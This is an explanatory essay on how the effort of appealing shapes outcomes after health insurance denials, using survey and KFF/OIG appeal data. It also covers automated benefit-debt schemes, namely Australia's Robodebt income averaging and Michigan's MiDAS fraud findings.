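The Commonwealth Fund surveyed 4,589 privately insured adults under 65 between July and October 2025. Twenty-one percent recalled an insurer refusing, in the past year, to cover care that a doctor had recommended for them or a family member. Thirteen percent had a prior authorization denial, 8 percent had a claim denied after the care was provided, and 1 percent had both.

Only about half of the people who had a denial appealed. That share is probably too high for denials in general, because people forget denials that cost them nothing, and some may count a complaint by phone as an appeal.

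The reasons for not appealing were mostly about information. Among people who let a prior authorization denial stand, 43 percent doubted an appeal would make a difference, 34 percent were not sure they had the right to appeal, and 32 percent did not know whom to contact, according to AJMC's *How Often Do Health Insurers Deny Doctor-Recommended Care?* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Commonwealth Fund* reports that 56 percent of people who did not appeal a claim denial were unsure whether they had the right to. Most of them probably did, since federal law requires nearly all private plans to offer an internal appeal.

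Of the people who challenged a prior authorization denial, 30 percent got the recommended care approved and another 25 percent got something else approved. A third of those who challenged a claim denial had the bill reduced or canceled. The people who gave up may have had weaker cases and so might have done worse, but many of them didn't know enough to judge the strength of their cases.

Forty-three percent of people with a denied claim said their household was still paying off medical debt from it. The original bill was under $1,000 for 44 percent, between $1,000 and $5,000 for 35 percent, and higher for the rest. Debt doesn't show that a denial was wrong, since a correct one leaves the same bill, but it makes waiting for an appeal riskier. More than 60 percent of people who received a decision on a claim appeal had waited at least a month for it. In the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups,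 some patients said providers had threatened to send the bill to collections while they waited. Oscar, a man in his 30s with a denied claim for lab tests, was busy and worried about his credit, so he just paid.

Doctors give up too, although they know the system much better. In the AMA survey, 59 percent said they don't appeal because experience has taught them it won't work, 52 percent because they lack the staff time, and 49 percent because their patients can't wait.

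Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, calls this "rationing by inconvenience." For *Rationing by Inconvenience* (2024), she surveyed 1,340 US adults and interviewed 110 patients, physicians and former insurance executives. Less affluent people were significantly less likely to appeal, as were people who underestimated how often appeals succeed. Among those who did appeal, Black Medicaid patients and people in worse health were less likely to win.

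These are correlations. Sicker patients may lose more often because they need treatments that are harder to justify, and people who never appealed may have decided afterward that an appeal would have been hopeless. But one would expect this pattern if the work of appealing, as well as the merits of the case, determines who gets paid.

Yaver found only modest differences in who gets denied in the first place. "The real inequity is in what happens next," Yaver said in the Center for Health Journalism's *Q&A* (2026). Shryock (2025) reports in Medical Economics that a study led by researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst found, by contrast, that low-income patients had more of their claims denied. They were also less successful at contesting them. In both studies, poorer patients fared worse after a denial.

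Samantha, one of Yaver's interviewees, needed a bone marrow transplant for Still's disease, an inflammatory illness, but her insurer considered the treatment experimental. She made calls from her hospital bed day after day, and getting the transplant took more than a year. Yaver tells her story in the Roosevelt Institute's *The Full Costs of Our Health Insurance Maze* (2025), which also quotes a physician who worked for an insurer: "We're told that denying things is okay because people can appeal." That reasoning would hold if appealing took no time, effort or money. Samantha wondered how somebody's grandmother, or a parent of four, was supposed to do it.

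### Guessing at the reason

Much of the learning cost depends on what the institution tells people about its decision. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the Canadian government's own assessment of its software for sorting visitor visa applications with what applicants wrote on Reddit. It shows people trying to understand a refusal from a letter that gives a reason they can't use.

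The title comes from a post about a friend who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. The friend reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stop. The refusal letter said the friend's "assets and financial situation are insufficient" for the purpose of the trip. It did not say how much would have been enough or whether the officer doubted that the friend had the money.

Other users compare cases to guess at the criteria. They advise applicants to show that they own property, get a letter from their employer approving the leave, and avoid any hint that they might want to immigrate. Each takes work, and nobody on the forum knows which one the officer cares about. Das and colleagues point out that people with unusual cases get less help from others' experience than people with ordinary ones. Guesswork can also lead applicants to shape or misstate their answers to fit the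 supposed criteria, which gives officers more to check and could slow processing for everyone.

The government's assessment describes the algorithm as not difficult to interpret, and reviewers at Canada's National Research Council praised its use of a decision tree, a series of simple branching rules. But even a perfect explanation of the tree would not show a refused applicant why an officer said no, because the software only makes positive decisions about eligibility. Officers make every refusal, without seeing the software's analysis.

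So Canada already does roughly what Mello and colleagues recommend for insurers, automating only approvals, but refused applicants still have to guess. A human decision with a generic letter can impose the same learning cost as an automated one. The evidence on how applicants cope is thin. Only about 5 percent of the roughly 3,200 posts were specifically about visitor visas, and people who post on Reddit about a refusal are not typical applicants. Many were planning a new application, not an appeal. A patient whose letter gives only "not medically necessary" as the reason has a similar problem, because it is unclear whether to send older test results, a description of the symptoms or a research paper.

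### Do burdens keep out weak claims?

Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued in an economics paper, *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982), that some burden is useful because it can help governments direct aid to those who need it most. An agency often can't observe need directly, but if it makes a benefit tedious to obtain, the people who need it least may not bother.

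Suppose an agency gives $100 to anyone who waits in line for three hours. Someone who could earn $50 an hour would lose $150 by waiting, so they stay away. Someone who could earn $10 an hour would lose $30 and still come out $70 ahead. The hours in line are wasted, but if they keep enough well-off people away, the agency can give more to the rest.

For appeals, the equivalent is that people with strong cases persist and people with weak ones drop out. The rule p × V > c predicts some of this sorting, which would let reviewers spend their time on the stronger cases. Free appeals could overwhelm reviewers with hopeless cases.

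But this screening works only if people know how strong their cases are, and many people in the Commonwealth Fund's survey did not know they could appeal. Appealing also has to be no harder for people with good claims, but illness makes it harder and is often the reason a claim is good. Nichols and Zeckhauser's example depends on time being worth less money for the poor, yet less affluent people in Yaver's survey appealed less. For small amounts, the burden does not separate strong cases from weak ones at all. If the bill is $80 and the work of appealing costs $100, even a patient who is certain to win would lose money by appealing.

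Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li tested the screening argument with disability benefits in *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019). After 2000, the US Social Security Administration closed more than 100 of the local offices where staff help people file applications. Deshpande and Li compared areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs later. They used the later group to estimate what would have happened if the offices had stayed open, because areas that all eventually lost an office were probably more alike than areas with and without closings.

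Applications fell by 10 percent and the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16 percent, and the declines lasted. If the extra trouble had mainly put off people who didn't qualify, applications should have fallen by more than awards.

If 100 people would normally apply and 50 of them would qualify, then after a closing 90 apply and 42 get benefits. If the whole drop in approvals came from people who stopped applying, 8 of those 10 people would have been approved, compared with half of applicants overall. Some of the drop may instead have come from people who applied without help and sent in weaker files. The burden would then have kept them from getting benefits even though they applied.

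The losses were largest among people with moderately severe conditions and people with little education. People with the most severe conditions were less affected. This gives Nichols and Zeckhauser some support, since those with the clearest claims tended to persist. Crowding at the remaining offices seemed to matter more than the longer trip. This suggests that the main obstacle was getting time with someone who could help, as it was for the patients who spent days waiting for an insurer to call back.

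The study covers applications for a benefit rather than appeals of a denial, and the two could differ. People who appeal have already received a decision, which may help them judge their chances, and an obvious billing error is easier to recognize than eligibility for disability benefits. Many people who qualified for disability benefits gave up even though the benefits are worth thousands of dollars a year, so it would take much less trouble to deter someone with a few hundred dollars at stake.

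## How many health denials are appealed, and what the reversals show about the rest

Federal rules require some insurers to report how often they deny claims or requests and how appeals turn out. KFF, a health policy research organization, analyzes the data in three reports. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers bills for care already received under plans sold on HealthCare.gov. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers requests made before care. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) uses percentages that the largest insurers posted on their own websites for 2025 and includes Medicaid managed care, in which private insurers run Medicaid coverage.

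| Plans and year | What the figures cover | Denial rate | Appeal rate | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace, 2024 | In-network claims, after care | 19% | under 1% | 34% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | All prior authorization requests | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2025 | Standard prior authorization requests, largest insurers | 12% | not reported | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, 2025 | Standard prior authorization requests, largest insurers | 14% | not reported | 47% |
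| Marketplace, 2025 | Standard prior authorization requests, largest insurers | 18% | not reported | 43% |

Marketplace patients appealed at least 262,982 of about 85 million denials in 2024, or 3 in every 1,000. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66 percent of the appealed denials and reversed the other 34 percent, the figure shown in the table. KFF's published counts give 63 percent upheld, perhaps because the government withholds any count below 10. Either way, insurers reversed roughly one in 900 of all denials. Patients who lost an internal appeal asked for an external review at least 5,881 times, or in about 4 percent of cases. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 34 percent of marketplace enrollees knew they had a right to an external review.

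Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests in 2024. They refused about three-quarters of these outright and partially approved the rest, for instance by allowing 10 of 14 therapy sessions. The share of denials appealed ranged from 1.6 percent at Kaiser to 19.9 percent at CVS.

### Two overturn rates for the same program

KFF calculated the 80.7 and 67 percent figures for Medicare Advantage differently, so the drop between them doesn't show that insurers became stricter on appeal.

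The 2024 figure pools all the appeals that insurers reported, so an insurer with many appeals counts for more. For 2025, insurers had to post percentages but not the number of appeals behind them, so KFF weighted the percentages by enrollment. For example, two insurers might have a million members each. One gets 900 appeals and overturns the denial in 90 percent of them, and the other gets 100 and overturns the denial in 40 percent. For these same appeals, pooling gives an overturn rate of 85 percent, and weighting by enrollment gives 65 percent.

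Kaiser's members, for example, rarely appeal, so its 2025 overturn rate of 40 percent barely affects the pooled figure but has more effect on an average weighted by membership.

The 2025 figures also leave out urgent requests and smaller insurers. They may include external reviews, since the government tells insurers in its guidance to combine all levels of appeal. It seems to have published that guidance only in early 2026, so some insurers may not have followed it.

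### Half of people, under 1 percent of claims

In the Commonwealth Fund's survey, about half of the people who recalled a denial had appealed it. The marketplace figure of 3 in 1,000 is far lower, but it is a share of claims rather than people.

About 15 million people had HealthCare.gov plans in 2025, based on KFF's enrollment figures. If enrollment was similar in 2024, insurers denied an average of nearly six claims per person that year. Many of these denials probably didn't matter to the patient. Administrative problems, such as duplicate bills and missing information, made up 25 percent of the reasons insurers gave. If a doctor's office files a new claim instead of correcting the original, the original still counts as denied even when the insurer pays the new one.

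Suppose 100 people have six denied claims each. Ten of them notice a denial that matters to them, and five of those ten appeal it. Half of the people who remember a denial have appealed, but only 5 of the 600 denied claims, or 0.8 percent, were appealed. The actual rate is even lower, perhaps partly because some people in the survey counted phone complaints as appeals.

The rate per claim is the right one for calculating what a denial costs an insurer. The rate per person is better for judging whether patients contest the denials that matter to them, though it depends on what people remember.

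### Who ends up appealing

The idea of selection into appeal comes from research on lawsuits. Priest and Klein argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) that disputes reaching trial are "neither a random nor a representative sample of the set of all disputes."

Their model places each dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct fell short of the legal standard. The plaintiff wins on one side of the standard and loses on the other. Neither party knows exactly where the case lies, so each estimates its position with some error and works out the plaintiff's chance of winning. They go to trial only if

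P₁ − P₂ > (C − S) / J

where P₁ is the plaintiff's estimate of that chance, P₂ is the defendant's estimate of the same chance, C is what a trial would cost the two of them together, S is what settling would cost them, and J is the amount of damages.

If a trial costs $20,000 more than settling and the damages are $100,000, a case goes to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of the chance of winning is more than 20 percentage points above the defendant's. Klerman and Lee show in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* that a gap this large is more likely in close cases. If the plaintiff places the case exactly at the legal standard and the defendant places it one standard deviation lower, they put the plaintiff's chances at 50 and 16 percent, so they go to trial. If both place it two standard deviations further down, their estimates are about 2.2 and 0.1 percent, so they settle, as most clear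 cases do.

Priest and Klein also predicted that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs would win about half of all trials. Later research only modestly supports this prediction, but nearly all of it confirms that trials are not a random sample of disputes.

The direction of the selection varies, though. Klerman and Lee describe a study by Studdert and Mello, who had experts read medical malpractice claim files. Ten percent of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23 percent of those without one, so the weaker claims were more likely to reach court. Klerman found the opposite in thirteenth-century private criminal prosecutions. For a time, judges took jury verdicts even after the parties had settled. Juries found 82 percent of defendants guilty in the cases that had not settled and only 37 percent in those that had.

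Health appeals differ from lawsuits because the patient or doctor alone decides whether to appeal. If they mostly appeal the denials they expect to get overturned, the share of appeals that succeed will be higher than the share of all denials that were wrong. But the burden of appealing also stops some people with good cases, so some of the denials that nobody appeals are wrong too.

The trend in Medicare Advantage weakly suggests that more denials could be overturned if people appealed them. The appeal rate rose from 7.5 percent in 2019 to 11.5 percent in 2024, and KFF found that insurers reversed more than 80 percent of appealed denials in every year. If only people with the strongest cases had appealed in 2019, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the overturn rate should have fallen noticeably. However, Medicare's rules for these plans also changed during the period, so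 the later denials may not be comparable to the earlier ones.

### What 380,500 reversals can establish

The Medicare Advantage figures for 2024 give a minimum:

- Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 percent of 4.1 million denials, or about 471,500.
- Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of those, or about 380,500.
- The reversals come to 9.3 percent of all denials.

So at least 9.3 percent of the denials did not survive review. The share that would have failed if somebody had reviewed all of them is

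9.3% + 88.5% × u

where 88.5 percent is the share of denials that nobody appealed and u is the fraction of those that a reviewer would have reversed. If u is 5 percent, the total is about 14 percent. If u is 20 percent, it is 27 percent.

The appeals data are consistent with u being zero, 80.7 percent, or anything in between, so it is a mistake to assume either extreme. People sometimes assume the higher value by applying the overturn rate to every denial, which would mean that insurers wrongly denied 3.3 million requests in 2024. That would be right only if people who gave up had cases just as strong as those who appealed. Treating the 3.6 million unappealed denials as correct sets u to zero. For marketplace claims, the same calculation gives a minimum of only about 0.1 percent, which is too low to help much in estimating how many denials were wrong.

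### A random sample of denials

Estimating u takes a sample that includes unappealed denials. CMS's auditors look at samples of denials every year, but they do not calculate an error rate. The best available check is HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a file review by the inspector general's office at the Department of Health and Human Services. It worked like this:

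1. The office drew a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had issued between June 1 and June 7, 2019. Three turned out to be ineligible, which left 247.
2. Experts in medical coding compared each request with Medicare's coverage rules.
3. If the answer depended on medical need, a physician read the patient's records.
4. If the physician thought the care was necessary, or was unsure, a panel of three physicians discussed the case.
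5. The denial counted against the insurer only if the panel agreed that the care was necessary and a coding expert confirmed that Medicare's rules covered it.

The office estimated that 13.3 percent of the denied requests (95 percent confidence interval, 8.9 to 19.3 percent) met Medicare's coverage rules, or about 1,631 of the 12,273 eligible denials the insurers issued that week. From a separate sample of 183 denied payments, it estimated that 18.1 percent met the rules. Those payments were denied mostly because staff had overlooked something or someone had programmed the software incorrectly.

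In 2019, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed more than 80 percent of the denials that people appealed, but the best estimate of the error rate for prior authorization denials was about 13 percent. Applying the overturn rate to all denials would have overestimated the errors about sixfold.

But appeals were not catching most of the errors either. Within three months, insurers had reversed only about 343 of the 1,631 wrong denials, so nearly four out of five still stood. Insurers had reversed every wrong denial in the sample that someone appealed, but too few people had appealed.

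The 13 percent could be somewhat too low, because a denial was counted as wrong only if a panel found it wrong, while one physician was enough to count it as correct. It could also be too high, because the insurers submitted the files three months after the denials, and some files may have contained documents that the insurer did not have when it decided.

The definition of an error is also somewhat uncertain. Insurers based many of the denials on their own criteria that are not in Medicare's rules, such as requiring an X-ray before a CT scan. CMS let insurers add criteria, but its guidance was too vague for the inspector general to determine which ones it allowed. AHIP, the health insurers' trade association, blamed unclear advice from Medicare for many incorrect denials, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). Since 2024, CMS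 has explicitly barred plans from using prior authorization to make coverage more restrictive than in traditional Medicare.

The sample is more than seven years old. It predates that rule and much of the recent growth in AI, and it comes from the month before naviHealth took over decisions about nursing facility stays for UnitedHealth's plans. Today's error rate could be well above or below 13 percent.

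The file review also found errors that would have been hard to discover through appeals. One insurer's software had picked the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapy provider, so the provider appeared to be out of network. The insurer noticed only when the investigators asked for the file on a $108 claim. It then told them that the same fault might have affected 163 other claims.

Insurers could check random samples of their own denials and publish the results. UnitedHealth recently audited how it develops its medical policies, but the audit did not evaluate how the company applies them, according to *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026).

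### Nursing facility requests

The HHS inspector general's office returned to the subject in June 2026 with *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, which covers requests to admit patients to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 insurers in the review denied 12 percent of these requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18 percent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of those appealed. The office took the reversals as evidence that insurers had initially denied some patients necessary care. The reversals also made it worry about the denials nobody appealed, though it did not estimate an error rate this time.

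KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) compares these results with the inspector general's figures for two more expensive kinds of facility. The last column here is the appeal rate multiplied by the overturn rate.

| Facility | Average Medicare payment per stay | Denial rate | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Reversals as a share of all denials |
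|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | $43,000 | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | $24,000 | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | $16,000 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

People appeal more often when the stay is worth more, and they win a smaller share of those appeals. The condition p × V > c predicts this, since a larger V makes an appeal worthwhile at a lower chance of winning. The overturn rates are very different, but the minimum share of denials that failed review is nearly the same for all three.

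The 95 percent reversal rate could therefore mean that almost every nursing facility denial is wrong, or that patients appeal only the ones they are nearly certain to win. A new review of case files could show which explanation is right. Patients have a good reason not to appeal weaker cases, because they are often waiting in a hospital bed. According to KFF, an initial denial delayed care by five to six days on average.

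The report also found that naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, handled half of all the nursing facility requests and denied 14 percent of them, compared with 11 percent when insurers handled requests themselves and 9 percent at other contractors. Insurers reversed 97 percent of the naviHealth denials that were appealed, which makes the 90 percent overturn rate alleged in the *Lokken* lawsuit more believable. This is not evidence about the algorithm, though, because UnitedHealth maintains that its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorization in May 2023. The alleged share of patients who appeal, 0.2 percent, also looks far too low for admissions, unless naviHealth's patients appeal much less often than others.

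Insurers and their contractors denied 40 percent of requests for people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11 percent for everyone else. The inspector general recommended that CMS find out why, and CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation.

### Do late documents explain the reversals?

AHIP objected that the inspector general had left out common reasons for reversals, such as a doctor's office later supplying missing information, according to Becker's *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*. An insurer that lacked a key record may have been right to deny the request on the file it had. KFF also considers missing information a possible explanation for high overturn rates.

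Older figures partly support AHIP. In 2018, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 86,193 of 1.5 million prior authorization denials (5.7 percent) after an appeal, according to HHS OIG. In the 2019 sample, 2.8 percent of denials were both wrong and reversed within three months. If the two years were alike, about half of the reversals involved denials that the reviewers would not have called wrong. But the confidence interval for the 2.8 percent runs from 1.4 to 5.7 percent, so the share of reversals that corrected an error could be from a quarter to all. The 2.8 percent also excludes reversals that took more than three months.

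Kaiser's figures fit AHIP's explanation too. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its reviewers should have less trouble getting records, and in 2024 it had the lowest overturn rate of the large Medicare Advantage insurers. That rate was still 51 percent, which is high for an insurer with such close ties to the doctors.

Individual cases in the file review are evidence against AHIP's position. One insurer denied a CT scan for a patient with endometrial cancer. The doctor appealed with more information and got the scan approved five weeks later. In the insurer's records, this would look like a reversal due to late documents, but the physician panel found that the original request had contained enough to justify the scan. Another insurer denied a $3,674 Botox treatment for incontinence, saying it lacked information about the patient's earlier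 use of the drug, although the doctor had sent those records with the request.

In traditional Medicare, where doctors can also leave out documents, reviewers reversed only 28.7 percent of appealed prior authorization denials in 2022. This suggests that missing paperwork alone does not produce an overturn rate of 80 percent. However, traditional Medicare required prior authorization for only a few services, and fewer than 5,000 denials were appealed.

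Medicare Advantage insurers have another reason to reverse denials on appeal. Any denial they uphold automatically goes to independent review, and losing there lowers the plan's star rating, Medicare's public measure of quality. KFF suggests that insurers may reverse denials to avoid this. Some reversals may therefore be of denials that the insurer still considers correct.

AHIP's explanation is plausible for some share of cases, but that share is unknown because federal rules do not require insurers to report why they reversed a denial. Insurers could settle much of the question by publishing how many reversals followed new documents and what those documents added.

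Even where AHIP is right, the patient qualified for the care all along. If half of the 380,500 reversals in 2024 depended on a document that arrived late, insurers would have had a good excuse for about 190,000 denials, but those patients got their care approved only because somebody appealed. A patient with the same missing document who did not appeal would have gone without the care or paid for it. An insurer can avoid this by asking for the document before it decides, which takes some staff time.

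## Automated benefit cuts and debt notices

A benefits agency can stop money a family lives on, or demand repayment of money it paid years ago. To do either properly, it must find people whose circumstances may have changed, then check each case. Software has made the first step very cheap by comparing the agency's records with another organization's, such as tax returns or flight lists. Checking is still expensive, but an agency can skip it by acting on a mismatch alone and leaving the person affected to prove the agency wrong.

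### Robodebt and averaged income

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. Unemployment benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Recipients reported those earnings to Centrelink, the department's benefits program, while the tax office held the totals that employers had reported, often for a whole year. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017) describes the online version, which began in July 2016:

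1. Software compared the earnings a person had reported to Centrelink with the tax office's figure.
2. If the two differed, the system sent a letter asking the person to confirm or update their income online.
3. If the person did not respond, or left some fortnights blank, the software filled the gaps by spreading the tax office total evenly over the period of employment. This is income averaging.
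4. The software recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and treated any excess payment as a debt.

The department then collected the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts, and passed some debts to collection agencies.

A simplified example shows how this could produce a debt that the recipient did not owe. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight (all amounts in this part are in Australian dollars). Recipients can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any of the benefit, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights and correctly receives the full benefit. Her employer reports the $26,000 to the tax office but says she was employed for the whole year.

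| | While working | While on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit after averaging | not claimed | $50 |

At an income of $1,000, she would lose half of $900, or $450, from each payment. Over 13 fortnights, the software calculates an overpayment of $5,850, although she owes nothing. The early system also added a 10 percent recovery fee if the person never made contact, which would bring her bill to $6,435.

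The error doesn't cancel out over the year. Averaging understates her income for the months when she worked, but she claimed no benefits then, so there is nothing to correct in her favor. People tend to claim when they earn least, and averaging moves income into those fortnights.

Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and few recipients had them. Around 5 percent of people on Newstart, then the main unemployment payment, had a stable income over a financial year, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. This figure doesn't show how many debts were false, because some people had underreported their earnings, and averaging could also make a real debt look smaller. The Ombudsman asked the department how often averaging made debts too high or too low, and learned that the department had never modeled this.

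### More notices and older payslips

Since 2004, the department had been comparing its records with the tax office's and finding about 300,000 discrepancies a year. It investigated only the 20,000 or so with the highest risk, because staff had to check each one by hand. For 2016–17, the first year of the online system, it planned about 783,000 interventions, or 39 times as many.

Much of the saving came from no longer asking employers for information. The department had legal powers to obtain payroll records from employers, but under the new system it left this work to the person with the alleged debt. If 783,000 people each spent four hours on it, as the blood test patient would on an appeal, the total would be about 3.1 million hours, equivalent to more than 1,700 people working full time for a year. None of this time would appear as a cost in the department's budget. The government expected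 the wider package of welfare measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme.

The work was also harder for the recipients than it would have been for the department. The tax office told people with simple affairs to keep their records for two years, but the system reviewed income going back to 2010–11. Some employers had closed or changed hands, and a former casual worker has no power to make an employer search its files.

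The Commonwealth Ombudsman describes a woman it calls Ms H, who left a job in November 2010, moved away and claimed Newstart. The tax office's data showed her working there all year, so the software averaged her pay across the year and produced a debt of $5,874.53. She uploaded her employment contract and bank statements. Centrelink wanted payslips and a certificate showing when she had left, but the business had changed owners several times and she couldn't get them. By her account, an officer told her that without those documents there was nothing she could do. A debt collector was already demanding the full amount. The department eventually reduced the debt to zero.

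Mr S, a security guard on irregular shifts, ran into trouble at an earlier step. The website showed him an annual income figure, and he confirmed it because it was correct. He did not know that confirming it would let the software average it, and he was given a debt of $3,777.43. That debt also fell to zero after he provided more detail. Ms D had her payslips and a diary of her hours but could not find out how to enter them. She asked for a reassessment online and says that at 2 a.m. the next day she received a text message upholding the debt. When a person at the department finally read her payslips, the debt dropped from $2,203.24 to $332.21.

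People who complain to an ombudsman probably have worse cases than most, so these reductions are not typical. The Ombudsman concluded that the debts were accurate given the information available to the department, which means the software calculated correctly from figures that might be incomplete. It also rejected calling the 20 percent of cases that ended with no debt an "error rate," because those people had only been asked a question and had answered it. That is fair, but it leaves out people who had a good answer and never sent it. They received debts, and the department's figures did not distinguish them from people who owed the money.

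The Ombudsman's assurances are also less credible now. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) notes that, according to the later Royal Commission, deception involving the Department of Social Services lay behind the Ombudsman's report. The individual cases are more reliable evidence because they include the department's own corrected amounts.

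A Senate committee heard that the letters did not explain why people owed money and that staff often couldn't either, according to an extract from the committee's report posted on the law blog barnoldlaw (2022). One person told the committee that after dealing with the agency, "I just paid the full amount."

### Tribunal rulings that helped one person at a time

Some people appealed successfully to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, the first independent stage of appeal, which could set a debt aside. On March 8, 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney, a law professor, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the debts were unlawful. According to a minister's account in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the tribunal found fault with averaging in 424 cases.

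The department neither appealed these rulings nor stopped averaging. It accepted each loss for the person concerned and kept averaging everyone else's income, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* describes. Only the tribunal's second-level decisions were public, so an appeal by the department would have exposed the reasoning to everyone with a similar debt. The Royal Commission found that avoiding appeals shielded the government from bad publicity.

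The department also had a financial incentive not to challenge rulings against it. The average debt was about $4,100, so it gave up roughly that much when it lost a case and accepted the result. A public ruling against averaging would have put all $1.763 billion of the debts in doubt. The 424 rulings amount to about one for every 1,000 people with a debt, so the department could lose every appeal at that rate and still collect nearly all of the money.

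In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services had also advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. The 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), but it continued for almost three more years.

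A Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato ended the practice. In November 2019 the Commonwealth conceded that it could not lawfully base her debt on income averaging, a conclusion a tribunal member had reached 32 months earlier. The same month, lawyers filed a class action for everyone affected, and the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone.

### The settlements

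According to the final figures in the Federal Court's 2026 judgment, the Commonwealth unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The debts had no proper legal basis, but some people still owed a smaller, equal or larger amount when staff recalculated their debts from real payslips.

In 2021 the court approved a first settlement of about $112 million. The government then set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an inquiry with powers to compel evidence, which made thousands of internal documents public. The documents supported a more serious allegation, misfeasance in public office, which requires showing that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were reckless about it, and that they knew or did not care that people would suffer. Two members of the class action went back to court,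 and on June 23, 2026, Justice Beach approved a second settlement of up to $548.5 million.

Of that, $475 million is for compensation, minus $35 million for the company that funded the litigation and some smaller deductions. People who repaid money can take $1,750 without evidence. Those who repaid nothing, or who owed at least as much as they paid, can get $1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone can instead ask for an individual assessment, which could pay much more but requires proof of loss. One objector said that people in hardship had often been unable to see a doctor or keep records at the time, so victims again had to supply evidence they were unlikely to have. The $1,750 payment partly addresses this problem because it requires no evidence. The court expects all fixed payments to be made by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028, almost nine years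 after the scheme ended.

Running the settlement may cost up to $60 million, or about $500 for each of the roughly 116,000 people who had registered by the time of the judgment. Averaging saved the department from examining each person's circumstances, and the administrators now have to do some of that work for people claiming compensation.

The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations. Some were direct responses to the ignored rulings, such as publishing important first-level decisions and bringing them to the attention of senior officials. Another would restore a six-year limit on recovering debts, which would spare people from searching for very old payslips. The Australian Government accepted the recommendations, some only in principle, and wrote in its response that existing checks should have stopped Robodebt long before the Federal Court found it unlawful.

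### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan had made a similar mistake before Robodebt began, with harsher consequences. The state's unemployment insurance agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for people who had worked while claiming benefits. Employers reported wages for each quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the 13 weeks. Someone who worked for the first five weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned wages during the next eight weeks of unemployment. Robodebt would have treated this as an overpayment, but MiDAS could classify it as fraud, which carried heavy penalties. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports fines of tens of thousands of dollars for innocent people.

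In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described how MiDAS gave people 10 days to answer a questionnaire and could automatically find fraud if they did not. They then had 30 days to appeal. Many notices went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended, so the deadline could pass before they knew of the accusation. State auditors found in April 2016 that the agency had not given people proper notice, which kept them from appealing in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

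MiDAS ran without human review from October 2013 to August 2015, and Government Technology reports that the agency has acknowledged falsely accusing about 20,000 people in that time. The system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in roughly the same period. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), the state reviewed only some of these cases and found that 93 percent of those were wrong. If the 20,000 people are the ones cleared by this review, the review covered about 21,500 cases.

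The auditors had also found that only 8 percent of appeals upheld the fraud finding. The overturn rate was therefore 92 percent, almost the same as the 93 percent error rate in the review. In Medicare Advantage, by contrast, the overturn rate in 2019 was about six times the error rate. Who chooses to appeal matters much less when one faulty method affects nearly every case, because the people who appeal have the same problem as those who don't. A high overturn rate is therefore much stronger evidence of a high error rate when the reversals all have the same cause.

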